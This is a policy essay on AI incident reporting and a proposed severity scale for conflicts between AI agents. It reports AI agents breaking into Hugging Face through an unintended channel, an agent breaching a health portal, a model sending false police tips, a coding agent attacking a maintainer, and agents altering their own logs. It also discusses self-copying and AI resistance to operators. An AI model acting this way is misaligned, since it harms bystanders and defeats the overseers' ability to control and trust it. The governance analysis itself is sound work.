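The first hard test of these rules came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's list makes this easy to understand, since no injuries are known and nobody has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the clause on deception arguably applies. The agents used a message board that OpenAI had not intended them to have, but using an open channel does not necessarily deceive the developer.

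The decision embarrassed supporters of the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). SB 1047 would have required reports of events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that bill.

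In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. The attack killed or injured no one, and it does not clearly meet any of the Act's other criteria. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Article 73 would be of little use here, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market and OpenAI was running an internal test of a research model.

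The attack was clearly a control incident under the federal definition. The agents' discovery of the message channel on 8 July may already have been one, and a report that day would have come three days before the attack. But the agencies published their definition three months too late for this case, and following it is voluntary.

### Delays before the deadline starts

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

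If both accounts are right, the breach went unnoticed for roughly one to two months, and OpenAI then stayed silent about it for another month. In a similar case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer.

A 15-day limit from discovery would have saved about two weeks in the Australian case and probably nothing in Philadelphia. None of the deadlines in the table would have started before someone noticed what the agent had done. Stricter deadlines can therefore shorten only part of the delay, and shortening the rest requires better monitoring. Allowing an incomplete first report, as Article 73 does, removes OpenAI's main reason for waiting.

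Anyone recording a conflict should note separately when it began, when each operator noticed it, and when each authority heard about it. They should also note who received the notice, because an email to a public inbox may satisfy a company's lawyers without reaching anyone who can protect the system.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

If a better law is to catch incidents like these, its criteria have to work on real cases. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and tried them on ten incidents. An assessor works through these questions in order:

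1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did an AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, the incident goes to the international level at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them together.
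5. What kinds of harm occurred, and did any reach level 4 of 5?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries may share?

There are three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate, *alert* means they should share information or offer support, and *discard* means no international response is necessary.

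Five of the ten incidents were rated *escalate*: the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed, a wave of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. The two alerts were the exposed Moltbook database and an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Nobody had identified that agent's operator or the model it ran on.

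The criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and a case of military targeting, because military uses are exempt. They also excluded a school shooting. OpenAI had allegedly failed to pass on its own system's warnings about the attacker beforehand, so AI might have helped detect the danger, but it did not cause it.

The test is more useful for showing where criteria are hard to apply than for measuring how often they work. The same team designed the criteria and judged the results, with no independent answer to compare them with. The deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified only after the team judged many cases together. Even then, neither reached the numerical thresholds for level 4, so those two results depend partly on judgement. None of the ten incidents was a conflict between agents run by different operators.

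### Why rules overlook incidents

The team traced missed incidents to four features of existing rules. One is that many rules require a report only once harm is confirmed. A developer may see a model's weights leak but have no way to learn what the thief does with them, so the report comes after the damage or not at all. In California's SB 53 and the main categories of the EU Act, the team found one full exception, SB 53's clause on deception, and a partial one for fundamental rights.

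The trigger in question 3 is meant to close this gap. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting before harm occurs makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Two agents with administrator rights fighting inside a hospital network might well meet all three conditions. But they would not set off the trigger if both operators could still switch them off, because nobody would have lost control.

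Rules also tend to assess each incident alone. At the peak of the deepfake wave, people used xAI's Grok to make about 6,700 images an hour. One image might rate level 2 or 3, but millions together could rate 4 or 5. The team suggests grouping incidents that share a technical cause, capability or context, with a different time limit for each. If ten pairs of agents built on the same model crashed ten platforms in a week, the crashes would share a technical cause, and a single report could warn every other user of the model.

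Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer that must report an "infringement of obligations" protecting fundamental rights would first have to work out which obligations exist and what would breach each one. SB 53's figures are clearer, but they leave out moderate harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) suggests defining measurable substitutes before an incident occurs. For a conflict, one substitute might be the number of times one agent reverses another's changes within an hour.

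Finally, most rules assume that an incident has a beginning and an end, but psychological harm among chatbot users has neither. It is too serious to ignore, but a rule that treated it as a permanent emergency would make escalation meaningless. Banks handle fraud by setting a tolerable level of losses and acting when losses exceed it. Operators could treat constant low-level friction between agents the same way. If two agents normally undo each other's work 20 times a day, a jump to 200 is worth reporting even if nothing has broken.

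The framework also improves on the EU's single word by dividing irreversibility into four layers. An assessor asks whether people can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. If operators stop two fighting agents, recover their administrator accounts and rebuild a hospital's database from a backup, the incident is reversible on the first three layers. It is still irreversible on the fourth if patients lost months of cancer treatment in the meantime.

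### How banks add up small incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already makes banks and other financial firms combine related computer incidents. Gomez and colleagues list several of its thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than €100,000. For a critical service, an incident that passes two thresholds is normally "major", and the firm must report it. Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, appear to share a root cause, and together meet the test.

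Suppose a conflict between two agents interrupts a bank's payment service three times in two months. Each outage lasts an hour, costs €40,000 and affects customers in France and Germany. A single outage passes only the threshold for the number of countries, but the three together cost €120,000, which also passes the financial threshold, so the bank has to report them.

A similar rule for AI would catch many conflicts that do their damage in small steps. But under DORA, each firm adds up only its own incidents. If the same conflict interrupted three banks once each, each bank would count only one incident. Someone who receives all the reports would have to notice the link, and the banks would have to describe the cause in similar enough terms.

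### Where a conflict would slip through

The most basic gap is that the AI laws mainly bind developers, whereas most conflicts would be between agents that other companies run. Many of those companies will use models that anyone can download, and the developer of such a model may never hear about a conflict. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, and that rules should depend on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power used to train its model. The Toronto worm supports this argument, since it ran on a fairly small public model.

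Older laws fill part of this gap. If the platform crash destroyed patient records in Europe, the clinic might have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours. But this report would describe the lost data, and the clinic may not know that two agents were in conflict.

Partial information is probably the hardest gap to close, because each operator sees only its own side of a conflict and the clinic sees only an outage. Gomez and Machado found that the information needed to apply a trigger is often scattered among organisations that do not share it, and they recommend working out in advance who can see what. When a conflict occurs on a shared platform, the platform's owner is often the only party that can see both agents, which makes it the natural one to report. But the AI laws in the table do not require it to report unless it is also a developer or provider.

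It is easier to rewrite a law to cover incidents without confirmed harm. Legislators could require a report when agents with access to an essential service start disabling each other's accounts or undoing repairs, even if the service has not failed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* already counts an event that could have caused harm as an incident, and the federal practices also cover near misses.

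Unclear causation can stop a report even after serious harm. Each operator can truthfully say that its agent would have done no damage if the other agent had left it alone. Article 73's test, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, is fairly easy to meet, but a provider applies it to its own system. A better rule would ask both operators to report if the interaction between their agents probably contributed to the harm, and leave blame to be divided later. Without such a rule, an unanswered question about causation can exclude an incident at the first step, as the ricin case shows.

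Conflicts between states' AI agents may not have to be reported at all. The criteria in the stress test follow existing exclusions for military uses, so a fight between two military agents could be excluded at the second step, however much it harmed civilians.

### GovAI's proposals

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations. The brief proposes that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. These two changes alone would probably have made it mandatory to report the Hugging Face attack. The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, plans to fix the failures, and sharing of the lessons across the industry.

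Two other proposals, to trace actions to particular agents more reliably and to specify which data developers must keep, matter especially for conflict. Without both, investigators may be unable to tell which agent disabled the other's account first, or whether one operator ran both agents. The last proposal is to test safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

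The brief focuses on frontier developers, so its proposals would work best when a developer is testing many of its own agents. To cover two small companies on one platform, lawmakers would also need to adopt something like Matias and Zhang's duty along the supply chain.

### The case against wider duties

Companies already face several sets of rules, and more could come. The law firm article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's separate standard is at odds with the Trump administration, which wants a single federal law. A company with AI agents in several countries might have to send different forms to different agencies while its engineers are still trying to stop a conflict between agents. The burden would be heaviest for small operators, who have no compliance staff.

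Using a common form and letting companies file an incomplete first report would remove much of this burden. Lawmakers could also limit the reporting duty to agents that can damage something important. The duty would then cover an agent with administrator rights on a hospital's platform, but not one that can change only its company's own website.

Too many reports can also hide the important ones. Suppose 50 developers each report 40 near misses a week, or 104,000 a year. If an analyst can read about 5,000 reports a year, a regulator needs around 20 analysts just to read them. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting "actionable information to the right sets of actors", which is a reasonable argument against sending everything to everyone.

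This is a good objection to a duty to report every near miss, however minor, but a weaker one to reporting near misses in general. Companies could report routine ones as monthly totals and immediately report only those that put an essential service at risk or defeated a safeguard. A sudden rise in the totals could also reveal a flaw in a widely used model.

Legal exposure is the most serious objection. A candid report may record what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that it could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Companies may respond by writing less down. The risk of prosecution under the main US hacking law seems low for now, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access. But a company could still face a civil claim or a regulator's fine.

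IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour for companies that take part in reporting, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. International aviation rules set a precedent by requiring investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. The safe harbour should cover what a company writes in its report but not the damage its agent did, or the clinic could lose its claim for compensation.

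Reporting a conflict between two operators' systems is harder than reporting an incident that involves only a developer's own agents, because the other operator may have the most to gain from the report. It could reveal a weakness to exploit in the next dispute or evidence to use in a lawsuit. Both operators might be more candid if they reported separately and confidentially to the same regulator, which could then compare their accounts and tell each only what it needs to stop the conflict.

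## Building a severity scale that fits conflicts between AI systems

Suppose two shipping firms each have an AI agent that books loading slots at a port. The agents start cancelling each other's bookings, the port's booking system fails for two days, and food worth $14 million spoils. Nobody is hurt, but the same system schedules chlorine deliveries to the region's waterworks, which had only three days' supply left.

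A useful scale would let someone record all of this in a few lines, including how close the region came to losing safe water. Designing one involves several choices that each affect which conflicts get attention.

### What the rating is for

A scale for emergencies should rate what may happen next, and one for keeping records should rate what did happen. European aviation has a third kind, which rates how close an event came to disaster. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), authorities assess the worst accident an event was likely to lead to and disregard its actual outcome. Disregarding the outcome works in aviation because investigators examine serious accidents anyway. Nobody routinely investigates conflicts between AI agents, so a scale for them has to record both actual and potential harm.

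The two need separate ratings. Europe's electricity distributors make a similar separation. EU DSO Entity's *Supporting document CACS methodology* (2025) uses separate criteria for a cyberattack's potential impact, root cause, severity and gravity to decide whether the attack is reportable.

The scale proposed here is mainly for comparing conflicts and choosing which to investigate. A conflict's level describes only the harm it actually caused, and separate marks cover everything else. Emergency decisions depend on triggers that can apply even to conflicts at the lowest level.

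### What counts as one event

Counting each conflict once is usually more informative than counting every restart or cancelled booking. A conflict begins when one agent first acts against another. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an "end date" can mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, so the record should give both.

Several conflicts may also have one cause, which raises the question of whether to count them as one incident. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op as one event. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*, the centre left out an attack on Harrods at about the same time because it knew too little about that attack's cause and impact, even though the same attacker had claimed it.

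For AI agents, it would be better to record such a case as possibly linked. If a flaw in a widely used model makes agents hostile, other users need a warning before anyone proves the connection.

A simple rule is to group conflicts that start within six months of each other and result from the same specific flaw, faulty component or attacker. The six-month limit comes from the EU's rule for banks. Each conflict keeps its own severity level, and the group gets a level based on the combined harm. Twelve conflicts that cost $1 million each might all be minor, but a flaw that has cost $12 million deserves more attention. Statistics should count either conflicts or groups, because adding them together would count the same harm twice.

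Two conflicts do not belong in the same group just because their agents ran on the same model. Otherwise, when one model is popular, most of a year's conflicts might end up in one group.

### Which harms count

The simplest severity scale counts only deaths and financial losses. Raters can compare these across countries and industries, but a conflict that exposed a million medical records might look harmless. Including every kind of harm is fairer but leads to more disputes. A reasonable compromise is to set numerical thresholds for deaths and financial losses and describe the levels for other harms in words.

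A severity scale can count injuries with deaths if the injuries are severe enough. The aviation scheme puts an accident that causes one life-changing injury in the same class as an accident that kills one person. Under the same rule, a conflict that permanently disabled a patient would rate as highly as one that killed a patient.

The scale should also include the harm caused by stopping the agents. Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a large loss of control would harm society twice, through the damage itself and through the measures needed to contain it. If the scale left out the second harm, cutting off a region's internet would appear harmless. But the record should list harm from containment separately, or an operator that shut down early might look worse than one that did nothing. It should also separate losses to the companies running the agents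 from losses to bystanders, who never agreed to the risk.

### How far apart the levels should be

Tenfold steps are easy to remember and distinguish small events well, but a scale from one death to 10 million would need eight thresholds. Hundredfold steps need about half as many, and a poor estimate is less likely to put an event at the wrong level.

Suppose losses are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that losses between $100 million and $1 billion are as common as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. If early estimates are a third of the true loss, they will place about 48% of events at too low a level on a severity scale with tenfold steps, but about 24% on one with hundredfold steps.

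The disadvantage of hundredfold steps is that an event that kills 12 people can have the same level as one that kills 900. The illustrative scale therefore uses a tenfold step near the bottom, where most conflicts will probably fall, and hundredfold steps above it. The estimated deaths and losses should always appear beside the level.

### How to combine different kinds of harm

A conflict may kill people, destroy property and expose private data. The scale's designer can base the severity level on the worst of these harms or on their sum, or report each harm separately without an overall level.

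Adding level numbers makes no sense, because five kinds of harm at level 1 would add up to level 5, which on the scale below means at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in losses. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, avoids this by using the highest severity in any category, and it also reports how many categories of risk each answer involves. Wisakanto and colleagues also use the maximum, because an average would dilute the most serious risk.

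Adding the harms themselves makes sense if there is an exchange rate between them. If one death counts as $10 million, a conflict that kills nine people and costs $90 million does harm worth $180 million. But adding two amounts can at most double the larger one, so it changes the level only when the larger amount is more than half the next threshold. With such wide levels, this will rarely happen, so using only the worst harm is simpler and will usually give the same level.

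The worst-harm rule works less well when several harms have no count. The stress test by Gomez and colleagues showed that an incident can do serious harm of several kinds without reaching the next level in any of them. The record should therefore list the level for each kind of harm. If three or more kinds share the highest level recorded, the raters should consider raising the overall level by one and explain their decision. An automatic increase would tempt people to split one harm into three.

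Combining the ratings of many incidents is harder. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that shows which kinds of harm tend to have high ratings. It argues that ranking severity levels is safer than giving them precise numbers, because people often disagree about severity and the evidence is incomplete. For each kind of harm, it plots the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of each severity level and measures the area under the curve.

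However, this only partly avoids the problem with averages. Vei and colleagues note that their score is a linear transformation of an older index based on the average rank. The score therefore gives every step between levels the same weight, even if one step means ten times as much harm and another a hundred times as much.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, by Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, extends the method to combine direct, indirect and inferred harm in the MIT tracker's data. This drastically changes the ranking of the ten kinds of harm. Malicious content scores highest for direct harm but lowest on the combined index, while environmental harm moves from lowest to highest.

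The combined index measures how unevenly incidents are distributed among the levels, whether they cluster at the top or the bottom. By the paper's formula, a kind of harm would score 0.462 if all 1,498 incidents had the lowest rating. Environmental harm scores 0.461, so it seems to rank first because almost every incident did negligible environmental damage. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei acknowledge that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity. A table showing how many conflicts reached each level, for each kind of harm, would be more useful for deciding which conflicts matter most.

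### Who may set and change a rating

An operator can rate a conflict quickly because it has its own agent's logs. But it also has reasons to choose a low severity level, and it may know little about the other agent. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI developers, who usually see the first signs of danger but have the least institutional incentive to report them.

An outside panel is more trustworthy but slower. Computer Weekly reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre aims to categorise an event within 30 days, drawing on conversations with victims, investigators, lawyers and insurers. The centre publishes a report explaining each category, according to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*.

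A conflict needs ratings from both the parties involved and an independent panel. Each operator, and the owner of any shared platform, could give a provisional rating within a day, and the panel would confirm or change it within 30 days. Operators could raise their own ratings at any time, but only the panel could lower one. If the two operators disagreed, both ratings would stand until the panel decided. Earlier ratings would remain visible, with their dates and reasons, so that nobody could change the record unnoticed.

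### An illustrative scale

The following scale is an illustration made for this reference. No organisation has adopted it, and nobody has tested how consistently people apply it.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Other criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No harm outside a test |
| 1 | None | Under $10 million | |
| 2 | 1 to 9 | $10 million to $100 million | |
| 3 | 10 to 999 | $100 million to $10 billion | |
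| 4 | 1,000 to 99,999 | $10 billion to $1 trillion | |
| 5 | 100,000 to 9,999,999 | $1 trillion to $100 trillion | |
| 6 | 10 million or more | $100 trillion or more | Permanent loss of human control over essential institutions |

The worse of the two figures determines the level, and a loss exactly at a level's upper limit counts towards the next level up. A loss of exactly $100 million is therefore at level 3. Losses are in 2025 prices so that inflation does not gradually push events into higher levels.

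If agents wreck only the machines set aside for an experiment, the event is level 0. It becomes level 1 once anyone outside the experiment suffers any loss. At the other end of the scale, a conflict could reach level 6 without killing anyone, for example if AI systems permanently took over a country's courts, army and government.

The scale has no level called "catastrophe" because sources set different thresholds for it. Under the definition that Saeri and colleagues use, a catastrophe would start within level 5 for deaths but within level 4 for losses.

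### What the thresholds imply about the value of a life

Dividing each level's lowest loss by its lowest number of deaths gives $10 million per death at every level from 2 to 6. At level 4, for example, $10 billion divided by 1,000 deaths is $10 million.

The US government uses a similar figure to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. This figure reflects what people will give up for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

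The scale's $10 million is about 70% of the official figure, so it gives money slightly more weight relative to lives. Using $14.2 million instead would raise the lower limit of level 3 from $100 million to $142 million. If losses within the level are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about 8% of the events that are at level 3 because of their cost would move down a level. The official figure also changes often; it was $9.1 million for 2012. A round number that people can remember is probably worth the small loss of accuracy.

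Official values are also disputed. A February 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, discusses a Consumer Product Safety Commission proposal to set the value for children at twice the adult value. It cites a comment by W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University that the commission's approach had "no sound rationale".

A severity scale with thresholds for both money and deaths always implies an exchange rate between them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity levels treat very different harms as comparable, and that the choice of thresholds is a value judgement. If the exchange rate is explicit and constant, people can at least argue about it. Those who object to any such rate can ignore the overall level and compare incidents by their death tolls.

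The objection is stronger when losses fall on poor countries. If a conflict costs an island state $50 million and its economy produces $500 million a year, the state has lost a tenth of its annual output, but the event is still only level 2. A tenth of US annual output would be about $3 trillion, which is level 5. When a loss exceeds 1% of a country's annual output, the record should therefore also give the loss as a percentage of that output.

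The exchange rate is also least meaningful at the top of the scale. A loss of $100 trillion is close to the world's annual output, and an economic collapse of that size would almost certainly kill many people. Values based on small risks to individuals are a poor guide to how bad it would be to lose a society.

### Marks beside the level

Five marks describe what the level leaves out, and four more entries describe the conflict itself. The table shows how someone might fill them in for the port.

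| Entry | Possible answers | The conflict at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 to 6 | 2 |
| Potential level | 0 to 6, with the number of safeguards left | 3, with one safeguard left |
| Spread | Number of operators, countries and essential services affected | Two operators, one country, one essential service |
| Control | The operator can stop it, only others can, or no one yet has | Both operators could stop it |
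| Reversibility | Full, partial or none | Partial, because the food is lost |
| Confidence | Known, estimated or unknown, for each entry | Loss and potential level estimated, the rest known |
| Who acted against whom | A description of each side's actions | Each agent cancelled the other's bookings |
| Shared model or component | Yes, no or unknown | Yes, the same model |
| Self-copying | Yes, no or unknown | No |
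| Operators' knowledge | When each operator learned of the conflict | Neither knew until the second day |

*Spread* distinguishes conflicts with the same total cost. The Cyber Monitoring Centre called the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op "narrow and deep", in contrast to the "shallow and broad" CrowdStrike failure, which cost each victim much less, according to Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*. Two firms that lose $25 million each in a conflict can probably settle the matter with their insurers. If 50,000 households lose $1,000 each instead, the total is the same, but many victims may never find out what happened.

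The rater should answer *Control* separately for each agent, because stopping only one may let the other win, and use the worse answer as the overall mark. "No one yet has" covers more cases than the definition Gruetzemacher adopts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. That definition requires regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. A fight in its first hour may be easy to stop once somebody notices it, so the rater should also note whether anyone has tried to stop it and failed.

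Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system working against its operators might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. If either agent has copied itself, the mark should therefore stay at "no one yet has" until someone has searched for the copies.

*Reversibility* covers people as well as machines, so the mark should reflect the harm that would remain after engineers had repaired everything they could.

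Raters record their *confidence* so that readers know which parts of the rating may change. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that initial reports say whether each answer is known, estimated or unknown. Raters must not count an unknown loss as zero. They can give a range, such as "level 2 to 3", until they know more.

The entries about the conflict help people prevent the next one. Recording who acted against whom shows whether both agents attacked or one only defended itself. The entry on shared components shows who else may be at risk, and the entry on self-copying shows whether suspending the original agents would be enough. Recording what the operators knew separates a conflict they failed to stop from one they never noticed. At the port, either firm could have ended the dispute on the first day if it had noticed, so an alarm for repeated cancellations would have helped more than a better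 way to switch off agents.

### How to keep potential levels realistic

Raters can imagine almost any dispute between agents ending in disaster. If they always recorded the worst conceivable outcome, most incidents would get a potential level of 5 or 6, and the ratings would not help distinguish the more dangerous incidents from the rest.

The aviation scheme limits this by having assessors identify the worst *likely* outcome and then measure how close the event came to it. The scheme lists eight barriers against accidents, from aircraft design to last-moment recovery, and weights each from 1 to 5. Assessors add the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of the later barriers that were still working.

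Suppose two airliners could have collided and killed more than 100 people. If planners noticed the problem before take-off and every later barrier was intact, the weights add up to 12, which the scheme treats as low risk. If only a last-second turn prevented the collision, and only luck could have helped after that, the weights add up to 2, which the scheme treats as high risk. Nobody was hurt in either case, but the second case's numerical score is 100,000 times the first's.

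Nobody has enough data to give such weights to safeguards against AI conflicts. Raters could instead count the independent safeguards that were left when the conflict ended, and record "none", "one" or "two or more". A safeguard counts only if someone can name it and explain why it would have worked against the agents involved. Two alarms that depend on the same server count as one. Luck does not count, although the aviation scheme includes it in one of its barriers.

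Raters should also write out the steps from the event to the potential outcome. Each step should have happened before or been shown to be possible in a test. At the port, another two days of conflict would have used up the chlorine. People might then have drunk unsafe water, and outbreaks from untreated water have killed people before. The remaining safeguard was an emergency delivery by road from another region. Ten or more deaths were a credible outcome, so the potential level is 3. A claim that the conflict could have started a war would fail this requirement at its first step.

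This method will miss some dangers that have no precedent. Raters can describe these dangers in a note for investigators without raising the potential level.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

A conflict may need outside help while it is still at level 0. Each of the following conditions would oblige an operator or platform owner to alert the national cyber agency immediately, whatever the level:

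- An agent is acting against another on systems that its operator does not run, and its operator cannot stop it.
- An agent involved in the conflict has copied itself to a machine that its operator does not run.
- Agents with access to an essential service are disabling each other's accounts or undoing engineers' repairs.
- The potential level is 4 or higher, and no more than one safeguard is left.
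- The same flaw has caused conflicts at three or more unrelated operators.

The first condition covers loss of control across operators, which is especially urgent because the people who can see the damage may have no authority over the agent causing it. The last condition applies the grouping rule early. Three conflicts that each cost $10,000 would remain at level 1 even when combined, but they may reveal a flaw in thousands of other agents.

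A trigger requires a phone call and a short message but does not by itself require anyone to shut down a service, so false alarms cause little disruption. The platform owner may also want some triggers to start an automatic response, because agents can do a lot of damage before anyone answers the phone.

Gruetzemacher's framework is useful for deciding which response to automate. It separates accidental loss of control, such as agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, from deliberate resistance by an AI system to its operators. Circuit breakers suit accidental cases. They interrupt the interaction automatically and are quick to reset, like a pause in stock trading. For example, a circuit breaker could freeze all changes to the port's bookings for ten minutes. An agent that deliberately resists may adapt to a pause or wait for it to end, so people need to plan and authorise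 stronger measures in stages.

### False precision

A single-digit severity rating can make a rough guess look like a measurement. Vei and colleagues cite research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because they lack information. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad levels because a precise figure for an unprecedented event would imply knowledge that nobody has.

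Broad levels do not help with events near a threshold. A loss of $99 million is at level 2 and a loss of $101 million is at level 3, although no investigator could reliably tell them apart. Giving a range and showing the underlying estimate makes the rating less misleading, but a law that attached large penalties to level 3 would still treat the two cases very differently.

Before adopting the scale, an organisation could test whether people use it consistently by asking five people to rate the same 20 real and invented conflicts independently. If their ratings often differed by more than one level, the descriptions of the levels would need more work. The trial should include conflicts in which the two operators give contradictory accounts, because these will probably be the hardest to rate.

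### Harms that nobody can count

Fear, loss of privacy and damage to democracy have no natural unit of measurement. Leaving them out would make the scale tidier but incomplete, because people do suffer these harms.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* shows a practical way to rate such harms. It describes what severities of 1, 3 and 5 look like in each category and allows a 2 or a 4 for cases in between. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, for example, while suggesting a saline rinse is a 1. A scale for conflicts could use similar descriptions:

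| Level | Privacy | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents expose the contact details of a few thousand customers | A town's benefits office cannot make payments for a week |
| 3 | Agents publish the medical records of several million people | A country has to repeat a national election |
| 5 | People in several large countries live under constant surveillance for years | Several large countries lose free elections for years |

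These descriptions involve value judgements that no formula can settle. Researchers could test them by asking people which of two events is worse. If most people thought a leak of millions of medical records was less serious than a conflict that killed ten people, the leak would belong at a lower level. The people asked should include those most likely to be affected, since engineers and patients may disagree about how much a medical secret matters.

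Gomez and colleagues also suggest adjusting severity for vulnerable victims, such as children or people with psychosis. This makes sense for harms described in words, but for deaths and injuries it could count the same harm twice. For example, people on home ventilators are more likely to die in a power cut, and the number of deaths already reflects this. Adjusting the level would also imply that some deaths matter more than others, so it seems better to record who the victims were and leave the level unchanged.

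### Pressure to choose a lower level

An operator that fears fines, lawsuits or lost customers may rate a conflict too low, and even honest staff may choose the lower of two plausible estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest justified estimate when they make forecasts. The same rule suits provisional ratings of a conflict, because missing a serious event is usually worse than reviewing a minor one. The panel's final rating should use the best estimate, so that official statistics don't exaggerate the damage.

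Conflicts between AI systems have a safeguard against underreporting that other incidents lack, because they usually involve two operators with opposing interests. Each operator may play down its own agent's part, but it has good reason to report what the other agent did, and the panel can compare their logs. This safeguard disappears if one company runs both agents or if the two operators agree to keep quiet.

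The panel can also look for signs that operators are underreporting losses. If an unusual number report losses of between $9 million and $10 million, and very few report slightly more, some are probably lowering their estimates to stay at level 1.

There may also be pressure to overstate severity. A company might exaggerate its losses to win compensation, and a firm that sells security software benefits when conflicts look frightening. Publishing the evidence for each rating makes both overstated and understated ratings easier to challenge. It would help even more to base penalties on what an operator did, such as ignoring an alarm, rather than on the severity rating, because operators would then have less to gain from disputing the rating.

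## Rating four cases on the scale

The port conflict was easy to rate because the example supplied every fact. In a real conflict, the facts are scattered among companies that may not want to share them, and some are lost within weeks.

### The evidence a rater needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the evidence about an agent into three kinds: activity logs, which record all of the agent's inputs and outputs; documentation of the system and access to it; and information about the tools the agent used. The framework applies to one agent at a time. Rating a conflict requires the same evidence for every agent involved, plus figures for the harm, which no agent's log contains.

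| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it helps to rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs with times | Each agent's operator or developer | Who acted against whom, control |
| Agents' identities, accounts and permissions | Operators and the platform owner | Spread, potential level |
| Model versions and recent changes | Developers | Shared model or component |
| State of the shared system before and after | Platform owner | Reversibility |
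| Financial losses, deaths and injuries | Victims, hospitals and insurers | Level |

The logs are the most urgent item. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer normally stored nothing. If a conflict goes unnoticed for six weeks, the developer may have no logs of it. A rater should ask everyone to preserve their records before arguing about access. Ezell and colleagues suggest including only redacted logs in an initial report and giving investigators the full versions on request.

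When a rater combines two operators' logs, the result may show the wrong agent striking first if one operator's clock runs 20 seconds fast. The rater can correct for this by aligning the logs on an event that both recorded, such as a restart of the platform.

Important evidence may also be outside both companies. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on a code sandbox, an environment for running programs, according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A rater should also check an agent's own log against records the agent could not change, because METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

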